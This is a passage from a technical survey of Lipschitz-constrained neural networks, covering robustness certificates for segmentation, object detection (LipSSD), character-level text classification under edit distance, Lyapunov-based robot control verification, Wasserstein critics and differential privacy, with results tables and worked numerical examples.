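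Constraining the network also lowers accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained the Lipschitz version for accuracy alone, it reached a mean IoU of 51.80% on Cityscapes, compared with 64.55% for the ordinary network. The Lipschitz version's certificates were then too small to be useful.

### Object detection

An object detector outputs a varying number of boxes, each with a class and a position. Post-processing then discards low-scoring boxes and, in a step called non-maximum suppression, keeps only the best of several overlapping ones. A certificate would have to cover the whole process, because a box can move off the object while its class stays the same, and a small change in score can decide which of two overlapping boxes is kept.

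In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) measure how well a constrained detector withstands attacks, but they offer no certificate. They start from SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. They replace its convolutions with orthogonalized ones, ReLU with GroupSort, and max pooling with L2 pooling except in one layer with overlapping windows, whose Lipschitz constant is 3. They constrain the layers that compute class scores but not the final layers that compute box coordinates, because they consider it an open question how well Lipschitz networks handle regression. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions' outputs, which improves performance on clean images but raises the Lipschitz constant.

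The table gives mean average precision in percent. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%. The first attack targets the boxes' positions, and the second is meant to make the detector miss objects.

| Data and attack size | Detector | Clean | Position attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 20 kinds of object, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
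| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, road traffic, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, airport runways, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

The constraint lowers clean performance by at most three points on traffic and runway data, but by up to 22 points on the more varied Pascal VOC. The figures measured under attack are only upper limits on worst-case performance.

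The constraint also complements adversarial training. On Pascal VOC at attack size 5.0, adversarially trained SLipSSD did slightly worse than adversarially trained SSD against the two attacks used in training, but better against the other four. The largest gain was against an attack that changes the objects' labels, where precision rose from 38.4% to 53.7%.

Lébé and colleagues describe a certified alternative, median smoothing, which gives guarantees for both boxes and classes but needs 2,000 passes per image.

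### Text under edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric, so the definition of a Lipschitz constant carries over. If one edit changes a score difference by at most 1 and the margin is 2.6, two edits cannot change the prediction. In general, the certified number of edits is the largest whole number below the margin divided by the constant.

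*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies Lipschitz constraints to convolutional text classifiers, using a method called LipsLev. The hidden layers contain sequences of vectors, so LipsLev measures changes there with the ERP distance, which is related to Levenshtein distance. Replacing a vector adds the length of the difference between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length. LipsLev calculates a constant for each layer and divides the layer's output by it. For a convolution, which has one weight matrix for each position in its window, this constant is the sum of the matrices' norms.

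That constant is correct for replacements but too small for insertions and deletions, which also shift the text that follows. Suppose a text alternates between the letters a and b, represented by 1 and −1. A filter of width 10 computes half the difference between the first and last letters in its window. These letters always differ, so the output alternates between 1 and −1. Doubling an "a" in the middle makes the output zero in nine windows. After ReLU, the sum over all positions falls by 4, but the printed theorem bounds the change at 2. A constant six times as large is enough for a single layer of this width, because when the old and new windows are matched as well as possible, each weight matrix contributes to at most six differences.

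The published results are proved only for replacements. On news texts, the best model had 74.80% accuracy and a reported certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Certification took about 0.01 seconds per text. Trying every single edit took 29 seconds and showed that 62.07% of the texts were classified correctly and that no single edit changed the result. There was no exhaustive check for two edits.

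The constraint substantially lowers accuracy on text. On movie-review sentences, an ordinary model reached 87.2% accuracy and the constrained one 66.6%, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. These models read single characters and have only one convolutional layer. Modern language models first group characters into tokens, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that extending the method to them would require Lipschitz constants for both tokenization and attention.

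### Control

A robot's controller should return the robot to a target state from anywhere in some region. Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove that it does. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves, much as a pendulum's energy decreases through friction.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network as the Lyapunov function and another as the controller. Testing sample states cannot prove that the function decreases everywhere, so they divide the state space into boxes. Let Φ be a quantity that must never be negative, and K an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Then everywhere in a box

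Φ ≥ (Φ at the center) − K · (half the diagonal)

If the right-hand side is negative, the program splits the box and tries again. For example, suppose Φ is 0.5 at the center of a square, K is 2 and half the diagonal is 0.3. The bound is −0.1, so the test is inconclusive. Cutting the square in half reduces the half-diagonal to 0.237. If Φ is still 0.5 at both centers, the bound is 0.026 and both halves pass.

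This can take a very large number of boxes, so Wei and colleagues also bound the second and third derivatives. These bounds need smooth activations such as tanh, which rules out ReLU and MaxMin for the Lyapunov function. With orthogonal layers, the bound on the second derivative grows only in proportion to depth, because no layer amplifies the curvature of another. Limiting the Lyapunov function's Lipschitz constant restricts little in principle, since multiplying the function by any positive number leaves it valid. The controller cannot be rescaled this way and may need a larger constant.

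The next table shows how long their program took on a GPU to verify the decrease for two-layer Lyapunov networks.

| Simulated system | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.71 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.29 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13.3 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

dReal, a general-purpose solver, took about 989 seconds on the pendulum when it finished within an hour, and failed to finish the cart with a pole in four. For the pendulum, the region that the system provably never leaves covered 71.86% of the state space. An earlier neural method covered 28.57% and a standard linear controller 23.28%.

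The proof allows for disturbances up to a known size, so it guarantees only that the system ends up near the target. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the system, or a proven limit on the model's error. The program accepts a condition once its upper and lower bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, so the condition could still fail by up to that amount.

### Wasserstein critics

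The Lipschitz constraint is part of the problem itself when a network estimates the distance between two distributions. The smallest average distance for moving a distribution μ onto another, ν, equals the largest value of (average of f over μ) − (average of f over ν) among functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 (see the section on activations). A network used as f is called a critic.

Suppose a plan moves each point x of μ to a point y of ν. Because the critic f has Lipschitz constant at most 1, f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖. Averaging over the plan shows that, for any such critic and any plan, the average of f over μ minus its average over ν is at most the average distance moved. The duality theorem adds that these two quantities are equal for the best critic and the best plan, which requires f(x) − f(y) = ‖x − y‖ for almost every pair that the plan connects. Since the critic's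 slope can't exceed 1, it must fall with a slope of exactly 1 all along the line from x to y. The critic may be flatter away from these lines.

Suppose μ puts equal weight on the points 0 and 1, and ν puts equal weight on 2 and 5. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 5 covers an average distance of 3, and the critic f(x) = −x also gives 3. A critic with slope 0.6 gives only 1.8, and one with slope 10 gives 30. Without a limit on the slope there would be no largest value, so the constraint is part of the definition of the distance and has nothing to do with defending against attacks. Because a critic with too little slope underestimates the distance, Anil and colleagues could use Wasserstein distances to test which activations lose slope.

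In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, the generator learns to reduce the Wasserstein distance between its images and real ones. The critic's slope, which guides the generator, does not fade when the generated images are still far from real ones. Brau and colleagues also describe a method for image reconstruction in which Lunz and colleagues train a critic to tell real images from poor reconstructions, then look for an image that fits the measurements and that the critic scores as realistic. Under an assumption about the data, the best critic measures an image's distance to the set of real images.

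### When an approximate bound is enough

If the critic in a Wasserstein GAN has a Lipschitz constant of 1.05 instead of 1, its estimate of the Wasserstein distance is at most 5% too high, and the generator still gets useful gradient directions. Many critics are therefore trained with only a penalty on slopes that differ from 1 at sampled points, which doesn't guarantee a bound on the slopes between those points. Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues developed for discriminators, also needs only an approximate norm to stabilize training. Brau and colleagues consider current Lipschitz transformers better suited to steadier training than to certification. LipSSD's measured robustness doesn't depend on an exact constant either.

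Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is a serious problem when the result has to be a proof, as in certified segmentation, text classification and control. It is also a serious problem in simulating audio circuits, where, as Brau and colleagues explain, Massi and colleagues use networks to model the nonlinear parts. The simulation repeats a calculation until the result settles, which a constant below 1 guarantees. Over a hundred repetitions, a constant of 0.9 reduces an initial error to less than 0.003% of its size, while a constant of 1.01 could let it grow to 2.7 times its size.

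Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example, typically by bounding each example's gradient and adding enough noise to hide its effect. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Béthune and coauthors that obtains this bound from the architecture, by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its parameters instead of its input. The bound for every layer is therefore known before any data is used. It must be proved, because if it were too low, the noise would be too weak to give the promised privacy.
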